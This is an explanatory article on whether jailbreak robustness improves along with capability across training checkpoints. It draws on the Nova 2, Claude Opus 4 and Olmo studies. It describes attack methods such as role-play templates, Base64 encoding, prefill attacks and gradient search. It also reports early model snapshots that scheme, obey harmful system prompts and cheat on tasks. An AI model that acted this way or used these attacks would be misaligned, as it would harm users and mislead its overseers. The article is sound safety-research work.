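# Whether capability gains and jailbreak robustness move together across training checkpoints

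## What are training checkpoints, jailbreaks and attack success rates?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts in many small steps. Developers save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a working model, so a tester can give it a set of maths problems and then see whether clever wording gets it to help with a crime. Maths scores usually improve from one checkpoint to the next. It is much less obvious whether resistance to clever wording improves too, and this matters to developers because they choose which checkpoint to release and how often to repeat their safety tests.

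### Checkpoints and the order of training

Checkpoints can be saved at short or long intervals during training. The Allen Institute for AI released *OLMo* (2024), an early open model, with more than 500 checkpoints from pretraining, one for every 1,000 steps. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) released only one checkpoint for each stage of the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

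The stages of training usually come in the same order, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents all of them for one family of models. Pretraining comes first and takes most of the time. The model is trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and other text to assign a high probability to each next token. This objective doesn't distinguish harmful text from harmless text. The model is then trained in the same way in two shorter stages, first on 100 billion tokens richer in maths, code and question answering (midtraining) and then on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has had little training in following instructions and almost none in refusing them.

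The model learns those habits in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate example answers, such as worked solutions or polite refusals. About 111,000 of the 939,000 prompts in Tülu 3's SFT data belonged to the safety and non-compliance category. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses two answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and trains the model to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The model's behaviour after DPO therefore depends on which kinds of answers the preferences favour.

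Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on answers it writes itself, rather than on example answers. A program checks each answer, and the model gets a fixed reward for each one that passes. Lambert and colleagues used RLVR for maths problems and for instructions with checkable constraints, such as an exact number of paragraphs, and that stage gave no reward for refusing requests.

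Real pipelines are less orderly than this sequence suggests. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included some instruction data in midtraining, before post-training began. For their larger model, they ran midtraining twice in parallel and merged the results, and they ran each post-training stage several times with different settings. A checkpoint labeled "DPO" can therefore be the one selected from several runs, so it is slightly odd to plot it as simply the next point after SFT.

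### Capability benchmarks

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, with about 1,000 kept for testing. The score is the share of problems with the right final number, even if the reasoning is bad. The Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters, or weights, scored 76.2% on GSM8K after SFT, 84.3% after DPO and 87.6% after RLVR, a roughly typical capability curve.

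*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests software repair using 2,294 real issues, mostly bug reports, from 12 Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The model receives an issue and the project's code, and has to produce an edit. A program then runs tests that the model never saw. Those that failed before the original human fix must now pass, and those that already passed must still pass. The best model in 2023 solved 1.96% of the tasks. By February 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that engineers had checked by hand, was 80.9%.

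Not all of that climb reflects better coding skill. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Every leading model in the audit could also reproduce details of certain tasks or their official fixes, a sign that the answers had been in its training data. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the successor's tasks are broken. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, also found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests, so a passing fix is not necessarily usable code.

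Leaked answers distort comparisons between checkpoints more than broken tests do. Every checkpoint faces the same broken tests, so these mostly lower the maximum possible score. But a later checkpoint has seen more text and has had more chances to see the solutions, so its score can rise without any improvement in skill.

### Jailbreaks

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a forbidden request by submitting a modified version of it. Sending harmful requests unmodified and counting the bad answers measures an unsafe rate rather than jailbreak robustness. A model can have a very low unsafe rate and still comply when someone rewords the request.

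Attacks come in three broad types, and *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tested one of each. A template attack puts any request in a ready-made frame, such as a role-play. A rewriting attack uses a second language model to read the target's reply, reword the request and try again. Gradient search uses the target's weights to calculate which small changes to the prompt would make a compliant answer more likely. Outsiders can therefore run it only on open models, although they can try the resulting prompt on a closed one. It also takes 3 to 10 hours of graphics-processor time per run, compared with an hour or less for the other two.

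The types of jailbreak test a series of checkpoints differently. A template uses the same text on every checkpoint, while rewriting and gradient search adapt the prompt to each one. The result of replaying a prompt on checkpoint 20 that a search found on checkpoint 10 is therefore little evidence of what a fresh search on checkpoint 20 would find.

### Attack success rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the fraction of jailbreak attempts that succeed. A judge decides which attempts count as successes. The judge may be a person, a simple rule (for example, "no refusal phrase appears in the answer") or another language model with written criteria. Robustness is resistance to jailbreaks, so a lower ASR under the same test means higher robustness.

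Suppose a tester tries an attack four times on each of 50 harmful requests, for a total of 200 attempts. If the judge marks 40 as successful, the attack success rate (ASR) is 40/200, or 20%.

The same 200 answers can yield a quite different figure, even though the model and the attack are unchanged, if successes are counted by request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published ASRs generally count requests, and often count a request as broken if any try worked. If the 40 successes fall on 40 different requests, that rate is 40/50, or 80%. If they fall on only ten requests, where the attack succeeds on all four tries, it is 10/50, or 20% again. If every request has the same 20% chance on each independent try, the expected rate is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%.

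If each of *K* independent tries succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, which rises quickly with *K*. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1% chance per try, which becomes about 60% over 90 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found a real case in an earlier study, which reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for gradient search on the same model, but used up to 392 tries per request for its own attack and only one for gradient search.

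So the number of tries has to match before anyone compares two ASRs, and four other things have to match as well:

- The requests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found questions such as how subscriptions to adult websites work. A model that answers those has hardly failed.
- The attack. On Vicuna, a small open model, Nguyen and colleagues recorded success on all 50 requests with persuasive rewording and on only 3 with translation into rarely used languages, under the same judge.
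- The judge. Over three models, that translation attack scored 96.0% with a refusal-phrase rule and 2.7% with a language model as judge.
- The sampling settings, which control how much randomness goes into each answer. When Chouldechova and colleagues raised the randomness on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, success on a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest settings, while success on the best of 49 tries climbed.

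Even a fairly measured ASR can make a model look better than it is. A model that refuses every request has an ASR of 0% but is useless. A milder form of this problem is over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests, such as how to kill a process on a computer, because they resemble harmful ones. A checkpoint whose ASR has dropped may have become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may just refuse more of both. Researchers can only tell which by also testing it on harmless requests.

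### Three comparisons that look alike

Claims about capability and robustness "moving together" can rest on three quite different sets of data.

Checkpoints from a single training run come closest to a clean comparison, because the architecture and training objective stay the same while only the amount of training and the data seen so far change. Capability and robustness move together if ASR falls over the stretches of training where the benchmark score rises. However, any two quantities that drift steadily in one direction over a run will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated, and having hundreds of checkpoints doesn't fix this. A more informative test is whether the intervals with unusually large capability gains also have unusually large drops in ASR.

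Released stages of one pipeline offer far fewer points. Tülu 3 has four at each size: base, SFT, DPO and RLVR. A correlation over four points is weak evidence, so it makes more sense to compare consecutive stages, for example by checking whether the move from SFT to DPO raised the benchmark score and lowered the ASR. Each stage also brings new data and a new objective. If ASR drops after a stage trained on many example refusals, the refusals are a better explanation than the improvement in maths.

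Researchers can compare different models to see whether more capable ones are also harder to jailbreak, but nearly everything varies between models at once. Vicuna had the highest overall ASR of the three models Nguyen and colleagues tested, whichever judge they used, but they decline to explain why because the models differ in design, training and sampling settings. A developer who can afford to build a more capable model may also be able to afford more safety training, which would make capability and robustness correlate even if neither affected the other.

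Robustness is high when the attack success rate (ASR) is low, so the correlation between capability and ASR is negative if capability and robustness rise together, and positive if more capable checkpoints are easier to jailbreak. Robustness can change a lot even when the correlation is near zero. If a benchmark score rises from 30 to 50 to 70 while ASR falls from 60% to 20% and then returns to 60%, the correlation is exactly zero.

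Results from comparing finished models don't necessarily apply to checkpoints within a training run. For example, attack success rate (ASR) could rise gradually during every developer's training runs while each new generation of models starts from a lower ASR than the last. Capability and ASR would then be negatively correlated across finished models but positively correlated across the checkpoints of each run.

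### Two starting intuitions

More capable models might be expected to resist jailbreaks better, because recognising misuse is itself a skill. A model that reads more carefully should be better at noticing that a short story is really a set of instructions, and at applying what it learned from a few thousand example refusals to a request that resembles none of them. Some early figures fit this expectation. Wei and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that GPT-4 answered requests for disallowed content 82% less often than its weaker predecessor, GPT-3.5. But GPT-4 had also been through extensive safety training, so the drop can't be attributed to capability alone.

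The opposite expectation is that greater capability gives attackers more abilities to exploit. Wei and colleagues' best example is Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. Large models appear to learn it during pretraining and can follow instructions written in it, but safety training probably includes few or no requests in that form. A model that cannot decode Base64 cannot follow a harmful request written in it. Wei and colleagues built attacks that exploited such gaps in safety training, as well as conflicts between following instructions and refusing. These attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts they evaluated, including all those from the developers' own safety tests. They argue for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, and doubt that making models larger will achieve this by itself.

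A more capable model may also give better answers when it complies with an attack, and some judges score those answers higher. The language-model judge in Nguyen and colleagues' study follows a published scheme, StrongREJECT, that scores a refusal as zero and rates any other answer from 1 to 5 for how specific it is and again for how convincing it is. The final score is the sum of the two ratings, minus 2, divided by 8, and anything above 0.5 counts as a successful attack. If an early checkpoint complies with vague answers rated 2 and 2, they score 0.25 and the attacks count as failures. If a later checkpoint complies just as often but its answers are rated 4 and 4, they score 0.75 and the attacks count as successes, so ASR rises even though the model is no more likely to comply.

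Both of these expectations can be right about the same model. A checkpoint that interprets text better than its predecessor might recognize and refuse a clumsy role-play jailbreak, but also decode and comply with an encoded request that its predecessor could not decode. The correlation between capability and robustness would then be positive or negative depending on which attack the tester chose.

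## What have developers seen inside their own training runs?

Outsiders can usually test only the finished model, so the best evidence on whether capability and robustness move together is probably in developers' records, and very little of it is public. The clearest published case is a conference poster by Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues, *Integrating Safety Testing into GenAI Development*. It describes how Amazon's responsible AI team and Chatterbox Labs, which makes safety-testing software, attacked successive checkpoints of Amazon's Nova 2 models. SWE-bench performance rose during training, but an intermediate checkpoint was slightly harder to jailbreak than a later, more capable one.

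The poster has no date, but it can't be much older than the models' release. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, gives 2 December 2025 as the launch date of Nova 2 Lite, one of the four models, and the poster lists the Chatterbox authors under Red Hat, the software company that bought Chatterbox late in 2025.

### How the Nova 2 tests worked

Outside testers often receive a model when it is final or nearly final, which leaves little time to fix what they find. Amazon and Chatterbox instead tested each version. Chatterbox's software, AIMI, ran inside Amazon's network, so Amazon didn't have to send an unreleased model to another company, and testing could begin soon after a checkpoint became available.

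Separate teams trained and tested the model. The testing team had members from both companies, who met "bi-weekly" (presumably every two weeks) to review the results. The training team received only high-level findings, such as the model's overall performance and descriptions of jailbreak techniques. Nobody at Amazon saw the test prompts, not even the Amazon members of the testing team.

This secrecy was meant to stop the model from learning the test. If the prompts had leaked into the training data, ASR would have dropped on those prompts without necessarily dropping on others. But a training team can still learn which techniques work. If it hears that the model is weak to role-play attacks, it can write its own role-play examples, and ASR may then fall further on the techniques in the test than on techniques that nobody mentioned. That is a reasonable use of test results, but it could make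 later checkpoints look more robust than they are.

In *Testing GenAI models alongside model builds*, Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues explain that AIMI has a fixed set of adversarial prompts for comparing models. It can also keep modifying a prompt until the model gives a harmful answer or the software runs out of modifications. AIMI can stack several techniques in one prompt, and the poster reports that some of these combinations produced a higher ASR.

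The poster compares SWE-bench with the ASR from "a specific Chatterbox evaluation", but its text doesn't specify which of these tests that was. The choice of test matters because repeated modification adapts the attack to each checkpoint and would normally yield a higher ASR than the fixed set.

### Better coding, slightly weaker defence

The main evidence is a chart and one sentence about it, in which Dupuy and colleagues write that they achieved better performance than an earlier checkpoint, but that "an intermediate checkpoint (v2) had slightly lower ASR". It isn't entirely clear whether "better performance" means coding or resistance to attack. If it means resistance, then ASR fell early in training and later rose slightly, but not to its starting level. If it means coding, the sentence doesn't establish how robust the earliest checkpoint was. Either way, the training after v2 improved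 the model's coding and left it slightly easier to jailbreak.

Amazon explains that developers normally improve a skill by collecting more training data for it or by running reinforcement learning with a reward designed for it. Safety responded differently, and adding more data "did not necessarily lead to a linear increase in defense". One reason Amazon gives is boundary data, meaning examples close to the line between harmful and harmless requests, which it added so that the model would not refuse too many legitimate questions. Red Hat gives the example of a model that should refuse to give instructions for making illegal weapons but still answer academic questions about chemistry or historical military technology. Training on such examples makes the model answer more requests that look dangerous, and a jailbreak is often a dangerous request disguised as an academic one.

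They also mention having to balance refusing jailbreaks with following instructions. Wei and colleagues exploited this same conflict in their attacks. Many jailbreaks include instructions about how to answer, such as to stay in character or leave out warnings, and a model trained more on following instructions may follow those too.

Both reasons are plausible, but the poster reports no experiment that isolates either one. Isolating them would require a second training run without the boundary data, or at least over-refusal rates for v2 and the later checkpoint. If v2 refused many harmless questions, Amazon may have accepted a slightly higher ASR to get a more useful model.

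Dupuy and colleagues also compared their two latest versions, which had similar average ASRs but different ASRs for individual attack techniques. Suppose one version has an ASR of 20% against each of four techniques, while the other has 5% against three of them and 65% against the fourth. Both average 20%, but an attacker who finds the fourth technique will succeed much more often against the second version. The average also depends on how many test prompts use each technique. If half the prompts used the fourth, the second version's average would be 35% and the first's would still be 20%.

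This also affects how to interpret the v2 result. The average could have risen slightly because every technique succeeded slightly more often, or because one technique succeeded much more often and improvements against the others mostly offset it. These cases would need different fixes, and only the second would suggest that a particular change in the training data had gone wrong.

### How much weight the Nova result can bear

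The poster describes the SWE-bench scores as relative and the ASRs as differing "slightly". Its text doesn't state how large the ASR gap was, how many attempts went into each figure or how uncertain the figures are, so the gap could be just sampling error.

The judge is another problem. Dupuy and colleagues found that it needed updates as the model's answers changed, and they updated it to keep its accuracy above 95%. That is still not very precise for comparing two similar checkpoints. If a judge gets exactly 95% of answers right, its mistakes can shift the measured ASR by up to 5 percentage points, upward if they are mostly false alarms and downward if they are mostly missed violations. In the worst case, the mistakes on v2 would all go one way and those on the later checkpoint the other, putting the measured gap off by 10 points, though real errors would partly cancel. Rescoring the saved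 v2 answers with the updated judge would at least have removed the differences between judge versions, but Dupuy and colleagues don't mention doing this.

The coding scores, too, are comparable across checkpoints only if the testers used the same agent software and the same amount of computation for each one. Amazon's technical report on Nova 2 gives Nova 2 Lite a score of 53.6% on SWE-bench Verified, and 64.5% with Amazon's own agent software and extra computation at the time of answering. For the larger Nova 2 Pro, the scores are 61.5% and 70.0%. These differences of about 9 to 11 points involve no further training. The testers may well have kept the software and computation constant, and the claim that coding improved over training is the less surprising half of the result.

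The companion report by Dupuy and colleagues also explains that the testers presented their results to the technical leads, and the training team then tried to fix the problems before later versions. One checkpoint's ASR could therefore affect the training of the next, and robustness can rise alongside coding scores simply because people keep repairing it. But repairs and advance knowledge of the attack techniques should both have pushed ASR down over time, so if the rise in ASR after v2 was real, it happened in spite of them.

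The authors work for Amazon, which developed the model, and for the company that supplied the test, so both companies have a stake in the results. The finding that a later checkpoint was easier to jailbreak is mildly awkward for Amazon, which makes it more credible. But the testing company sells repeated testing, and evidence that robustness can slip between versions helps it market that service.

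The poster, the companion report and Red Hat's article all say that safety is not guaranteed to improve steadily, but they describe one project and so count as one observation. The companion report is also an unfinished draft with no numbers. Its writers left a note under the claim that strength in one area may not carry over to another, asking themselves whether they had a data point for it.

Amazon's technical report doesn't help settle the question. Its safety section lists Chatterbox among five outside assessors and describes "consistent rejection of unsafe prompts", but gives no attack success rate for any version of Nova 2.

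### Early snapshots of Claude

Anthropic has published a case in which robustness improved late in training. Its system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), a report on the model's abilities and risks, compares the final model with earlier "snapshots" (checkpoints).

Many of the early snapshots were far too obedient to harmful system prompts, the instructions an application's builder places before the conversation. In one typical test, the system prompt told the model to run a medical advice app and help sell sham medical products. The early snapshots Anthropic tested complied in almost every case, while the final model's compliance fell back to the much lower rate of previous Claude models. The harmful instruction in this test is stated fairly openly, so the result is closer to an unsafe rate than to a jailbreak ASR.

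Anthropic also tested a true jailbreak, the prefill attack, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer and the model continues it. If the answer already begins with the first line of a recipe for explosives, the model may continue just to stay consistent. In an internal evaluation, Anthropic found that this weakness was "quite serious" in an early snapshot. Targeted training changes then reduced it, and the final model was only slightly more vulnerable than its predecessors.

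The early snapshots were also less coherent than the final model, so capability and robustness loosely improved together. But Anthropic describes the changes in words and doesn't report a series of attack success rates and benchmark scores. It attributes the early snapshots' weaker robustness partly to accidentally leaving out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts, which has little to do with capability. Fixing the problem took several kinds of changes to its safety training. Someone who plotted these snapshots without knowing about the missing data could easily conclude that becoming more coherent makes a model better at refusing.

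It can be hard to get a matched comparison between checkpoints, as one outside test shows. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, tested an early snapshot of Opus 4 and found that it schemed so readily that the group advised against deploying it. Anthropic attributed this largely to the problem with harmful system prompts. Based on similar scenarios of its own, it believed the final model behaved much like other released models, but it had no results for that model on Apollo's tests. A developer in a hurry to release has more reason to fix a problem than to run the same test on both the early and final models.

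Anthropic compared the base and post-trained versions of Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), though it tested misbehaviour in general rather than jailbreaks. It took transcripts in which the post-trained model had misbehaved, cut each one off just before the misbehaviour, and had both models continue from there. The post-trained model cheated on tasks and took overeager actions more often than the base model, but deception and destructive actions were modestly less common. The method may exaggerate the harm done by post-training, because every transcript came from a failure of the post-trained model. Still, the mixed result resembles the uneven attack profiles of the Nova versions, in that the same training can reduce one kind of bad behaviour and increase another.

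### What other reports compare

Developers save and test intermediate versions of their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests on multiple snapshots, some with safety training and some without, but the purpose was to track how capabilities relevant to catastrophic risks developed. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that its results come from the final snapshots unless otherwise specified.

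Other developers' published comparisons are mostly between released models. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) compares the safety of that generation with the two before it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra's jailbreak results with those of earlier GPT models. One of its tests uses a fixed set of prompts written by attacking models, and OpenAI notes that the older models' lower refusal rates are to be expected because the prompts were designed to jailbreak earlier models. Testers comparing checkpoints would create the same bias if they collected the prompts that broke v1 and replayed them on v2 and v3. v1 would almost inevitably look worst because the prompts were selected for breaking it.

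Readers also cannot build a reliable curve from the scores in successive system cards. OpenAI cautions that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores from older cards are generally not directly comparable with newer ones.

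## What does pretraining settle before safety training begins?

Anthropic attributed part of the weakness of its early Claude snapshots to a dataset missing from fine-tuning, which is a post-training problem. But pretraining might already determine some of a model's later robustness. Jailbreaking base models is a poor way to test this, because they refuse so little that there is almost nothing to bypass. Researchers have instead studied how base models represent harmful requests, or have varied the pretraining and then given every model the same safety training.

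### Recognising harm is not refusing it

When a model reads a prompt, each layer turns the text into a long list of numbers called activations. Maruyama and Pace used these activations to look for a "harmfulness direction" in 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from the untrained network to the finished assistant. They calculated the direction by subtracting the average activations for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. A new prompt scores higher the further its activations lie in this direction. The harmful prompts covered seven categories, such as violence and financial crime. All the measurements come from layer 15, where the direction worked best in the finished model.

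If a direction in the model's activations captures harmfulness, a random harmful prompt should usually score higher along it than a random harmless one. This happened more than 90% of the time even near the start of training, before the model had learned what the prompts meant. Harmful prompts probably contain telltale words that produce distinctive activations even in a network with random weights. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model reword the test prompts, the early figure dropped to between 60% and 80%, then rose unevenly over training. The point in training at which a harmfulness direction "appears" therefore depends heavily on the test.

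They also tested directions from one checkpoint on others. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 of pretraining worked poorly after post-training, while those from about step 80,000 onward worked on all later checkpoints, including the finished assistant. The last checkpoint they took from the main pretraining stage was step 900,000, so a lasting direction seems to form within roughly the first tenth of that stage. But this test used the original prompts, which contained the telltale words.

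Steering is better evidence because it tests whether a direction affects behaviour. Maruyama and Pace added directions from six checkpoints to the finished assistant's activations as it answered. The earliest directions produced gibberish or had no reliable effect. Those from around step 100,000 onward changed the refusal rate modestly and predictably, and those from post-training checkpoints changed it a lot. The direction also turned sharply between the base model and SFT, in nearly the same way for all seven categories, which suggests a general reorganisation of the model's activations rather than a new representation of harm.

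This work is exploratory, and the post carries an automated rejection notice from the forum LessWrong. The code and directions are public, so others can check the results.

One result hints that recognising harm and refusing requests are separate. The finished assistant refused about 32% of a mixed set of harmful and harmless prompts. Pushing its activations towards "harmful" made it refuse nearly everything, but pushing them the other way reduced refusals only modestly. If refusal depended only on perceived harm, the second push should have removed most refusals.

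*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) traced moral discrimination and refusal separately in an Olmo 3 model. It compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 when they match and near 0 when they are unrelated. At step 1,000 of pretraining, the directions that distinguish moral from neutral text had a cosine of 0.869 with their final pretraining form, and this rose to 0.999 by the end of pretraining. SFT then rotated them by about 40 degrees, and the later stages did not change them further. The refusal direction, which separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers, had a much weaker origin in pretraining. Its cosine with the nearest equivalent in the base model was only 0.155, about twice what a matched random comparison would give. Removing this direction from the finished model cut refusals on the test prompts from 25% to zero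 and hardly affected its moral judgments.

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) found a similar pattern in released OLMo checkpoints. The base model refused few of 60 harmful requests, while the SFT checkpoint refused nearly all of them and already had a working refusal direction.

A base model can therefore recognise a harmful request without refusing it. Models seem to learn this recognition in pretraining, and post-training then connects it to refusal. None of these three studies measured attack success, so it remains unclear whether a base model that is better at recognising harmful requests becomes a more robust assistant.

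### When should safety data arrive?

Developers can also put safety text into the pretraining data. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes a method that adds regular reflections on safety to the pretraining text. In a completion test of base models without fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 9.89% for an ordinary model and 2.92% and 1.01% for two versions of the method. Pretraining on the right data can evidently achieve some of what safety training does.

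In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested when to add safety data to pretraining. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. The safety data consisted of harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, example refusals and, in some models, harmful passages marked with a special tag. One model received this data from the start, others received it after 20% or 60% of training, and one never received it. Models saw only safe text unless and until they received the safety data. All the models then went through the same instruction tuning, which included some safety examples.

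Starting at 20% or 60% gave significantly more robustness against gradient search than starting at 0% or never starting, but only with SafeBeam, a way of generating answers that develops ten candidates at once and discards the half most likely to produce the "harmful" tag next. With ordinary sampling, the starting point made no noticeable difference to the attack's success. The comparison with never starting is a little unfair under SafeBeam, since a model that has presumably never seen the tag can hardly be steered by it.

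The best point in pretraining to start adding safety data depended on the test. On plain harmful requests, the models that started at 20% and 60% were safest under ordinary sampling, while the model that started at 0% was safest under SafeBeam. These results are hard to explain with a single mechanism. Models that started later also saw less safety data in total, and the error bands cover five rounds of sampling from each model rather than repeated pretraining runs.

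Sam and colleagues found that safe and harmful text was easiest to tell apart in the activations of models that got safety data from the start. The 0% start also had the highest average score on seven capability benchmarks, 37.2%, against 36.7% for the 20% start, 35.6% for the 60% start and 36.1% for no safety data. These capability gaps are small, but the model most robust to gradient search had the highest result on neither measure.

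Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, controlled the amount of safety data better. They added short first-person reflections on values to about 10% of the pretraining documents. One model with 3 billion parameters saw the reflections throughout its 500 billion tokens, and another saw the same reflections only in the final stretch. After identical fine-tuning, the late model was at least as robust to jailbreaks as the early one, and both were more robust than a model without reflections. (Three of the eight tests in their average send harmful requests plainly, so the figure is partly an unsafe rate.)

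An early start did affect the models' values. In moral dilemmas, the early model chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the late one. In a smaller pair of models, this difference was only about 4 points, while the difference in jailbreak robustness was about the same at both sizes. Safety data from the first token doesn't seem necessary for resisting jailbreaks, though it may be worthwhile for other reasons.

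### The last text before post-training

Late pretraining can also affect a model in ways that tests don't detect until the model is trained further. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of an early OLMo 2 checkpoint with 1 billion parameters and trained each on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text. One copy was trained on ordinary web text and another on safety text, which consisted of harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. After the same SFT, the copies scored within about a point of each other on refusal, capability and instruction following.

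The same DPO then reduced refusal of harmful requests sent without a jailbreak by 32.2 percentage points in the web copy and 24.0 points in the safety copy. Lu and colleagues got a similar result when they used reinforcement learning to train both copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 59% in both, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and only 6.1 points in the safety copy. The same gain in capability can therefore come with quite different losses of safety, depending on the data the model was trained on just before post-training.

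When Lu and colleagues trained on both safety text and web text, the protection mostly vanished if the web text came last. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests. A separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were, so the safety copy had mostly kept a general tendency to refuse, rather than an ability to identify harm.

The effect shrank from 9.1 points to roughly 0.5 points as the 500 million tokens went from about 1% of all pretraining to about 0.01%. Real training runs have late stages with a share close to 1%. For example, the midtraining that Ettinger and colleagues gave Olmo 3 was about 1.7% as long as its pretraining. No one has tested whether the content of a stage that long affects refusal in the same way.

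### 150 models with the same safety training

None of these timing studies reports repeating the pretraining from scratch, so it is unclear how much of a difference between two models is due to chance. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They used 25 data recipes, each a pretraining corpus with its own sources and filtering. For each recipe, they took three base models with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 100 billion tokens with different seeds. The seed fixes a model's random starting weights and the order of its data. They then ran the same SFT and DPO twice on each base model, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

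Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For each prompt, Chang and colleagues recorded the share of coherent answers that were not refusals, which gave every model a profile of how often each jailbreak worked on it. They correlated the profiles of every pair of models and corrected for the noise from sampling only 20 answers per prompt. They also measured how often an attack template that beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model did worse than it on the second model.

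| What the two models share | Correlation of profiles (95% interval) | Template leads of 10–20 points that reverse |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 (0.982–0.985) | 2.2% |
| The same data recipe, with a new pretraining seed | 0.811 (0.804–0.817) | 25.3% |
| Neither the recipe nor the run | 0.779 (0.766–0.788) | 26.6% |

The best of 91 templates on one model was still the best in 67% of pairs after a new post-training seed, but in only 27% after a new pretraining seed. Most of the drop comes from repeating the pretraining, and changing the data as well adds little. This order held for all 25 recipes.

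The seed itself is not really the cause. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more from its original seed, with the same starting weights and data order. Models built on these three runs had a correlation of only 0.844, much closer to the correlation between models from different seeds than to that between models sharing a run. Tiny differences in how graphics processors add up numbers make the runs diverge starting at the first training step, and by the end their weights are nearly as far apart as those of runs with different seeds.

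A correlation of 0.811 is still high, and jailbreaks that work well on one model tend to work well across models. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another run of the same recipe. The ranking of attacks and the response to particular combinations of template and request change the most.

Data had a larger role in average vulnerability. Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of its variance to the recipe (interval 12–70%), 32% to the base model within a recipe (16–59%) and 19% to the post-training seed (11–37%). The intervals are so wide that the order of the three is uncertain.

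These two sets of figures are consistent, because a correlation ignores the average. Suppose three jailbreaks work on model A 10%, 30% and 50% of the time, and on model B 30%, 50% and 70% of the time. The correlation between the two models is 1, but the jailbreaks work more often on model B, averaging 50% against 30%. If the rates on model C are 50%, 30% and 10%, it has the same average as model A, but the correlation between them is −1. Better data could lower the average for every run of a recipe and still leave different runs vulnerable to different jailbreaks.

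The judge missed many refusals, which is a real weakness of the study. It put average vulnerability at 52.8%, but checking a sample of its labels lowered the estimate to 27.8%. Neither number is quite an attack success rate, because an answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless. The main finding still seems to hold. When two of the authors labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, models from the same run agreed more than models from different runs, though the gap was smaller than with the judge's labels.

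The results also don't show that pretraining matters more than safety training, because all 150 models had the same safety data and the two post-training seeds changed only its order. Replacing the safety data on one recipe left the gap between shared and separate runs about the same (0.178 against 0.175), but the study wasn't designed to measure how far better safety data would lower the average.

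### What one training run can reveal

A developer who follows one model through training sees only one run. The model's average ASR may reflect the data fairly well, but which jailbreaks work on it depends partly on chance. If role-play attacks succeed at every checkpoint, the developer can't conclude that the data or the training method generally produces models that are weak against role-play, because another run on the same data might be most vulnerable to a different kind of attack.

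Even the average is unreliable when it comes from one model. Chang and colleagues found that comparing two recipes using one model from each ranked them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the averages of all six models per recipe. A single model's average was typically about 3.4 percentage points from its recipe's true average, about as much as the recipes differed from each other.

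Checkpoints from one run are easier to compare with each other because they share a history. Reordering the post-training data left the profile almost unchanged, at 0.984. So if two versions built on the same base model have clearly different weak points, as the two latest Nova 2 versions did, random data order is unlikely to be the reason, and a change in the training data or method is a better explanation. This assumes that the Nova 2 versions share a base model and that each technique was tried enough times. It also applies a result about finished models to intermediate checkpoints, which Chang and colleagues didn't test.

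The other big assumption is that these results hold for larger models. The models in the timing and seed experiments had 1 to 3 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model. Chang and colleagues found the gap between shared and separate runs at 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters (0.204, 0.211 and 0.171 on one recipe), but that range is too narrow to predict what happens at a hundred times the size. Repeating even one of their 1-billion-parameter pretraining runs took about four days on eight graphics processors, and the computation needed rises steeply for larger models.

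## Does each stage of post-training make a model harder to jailbreak?

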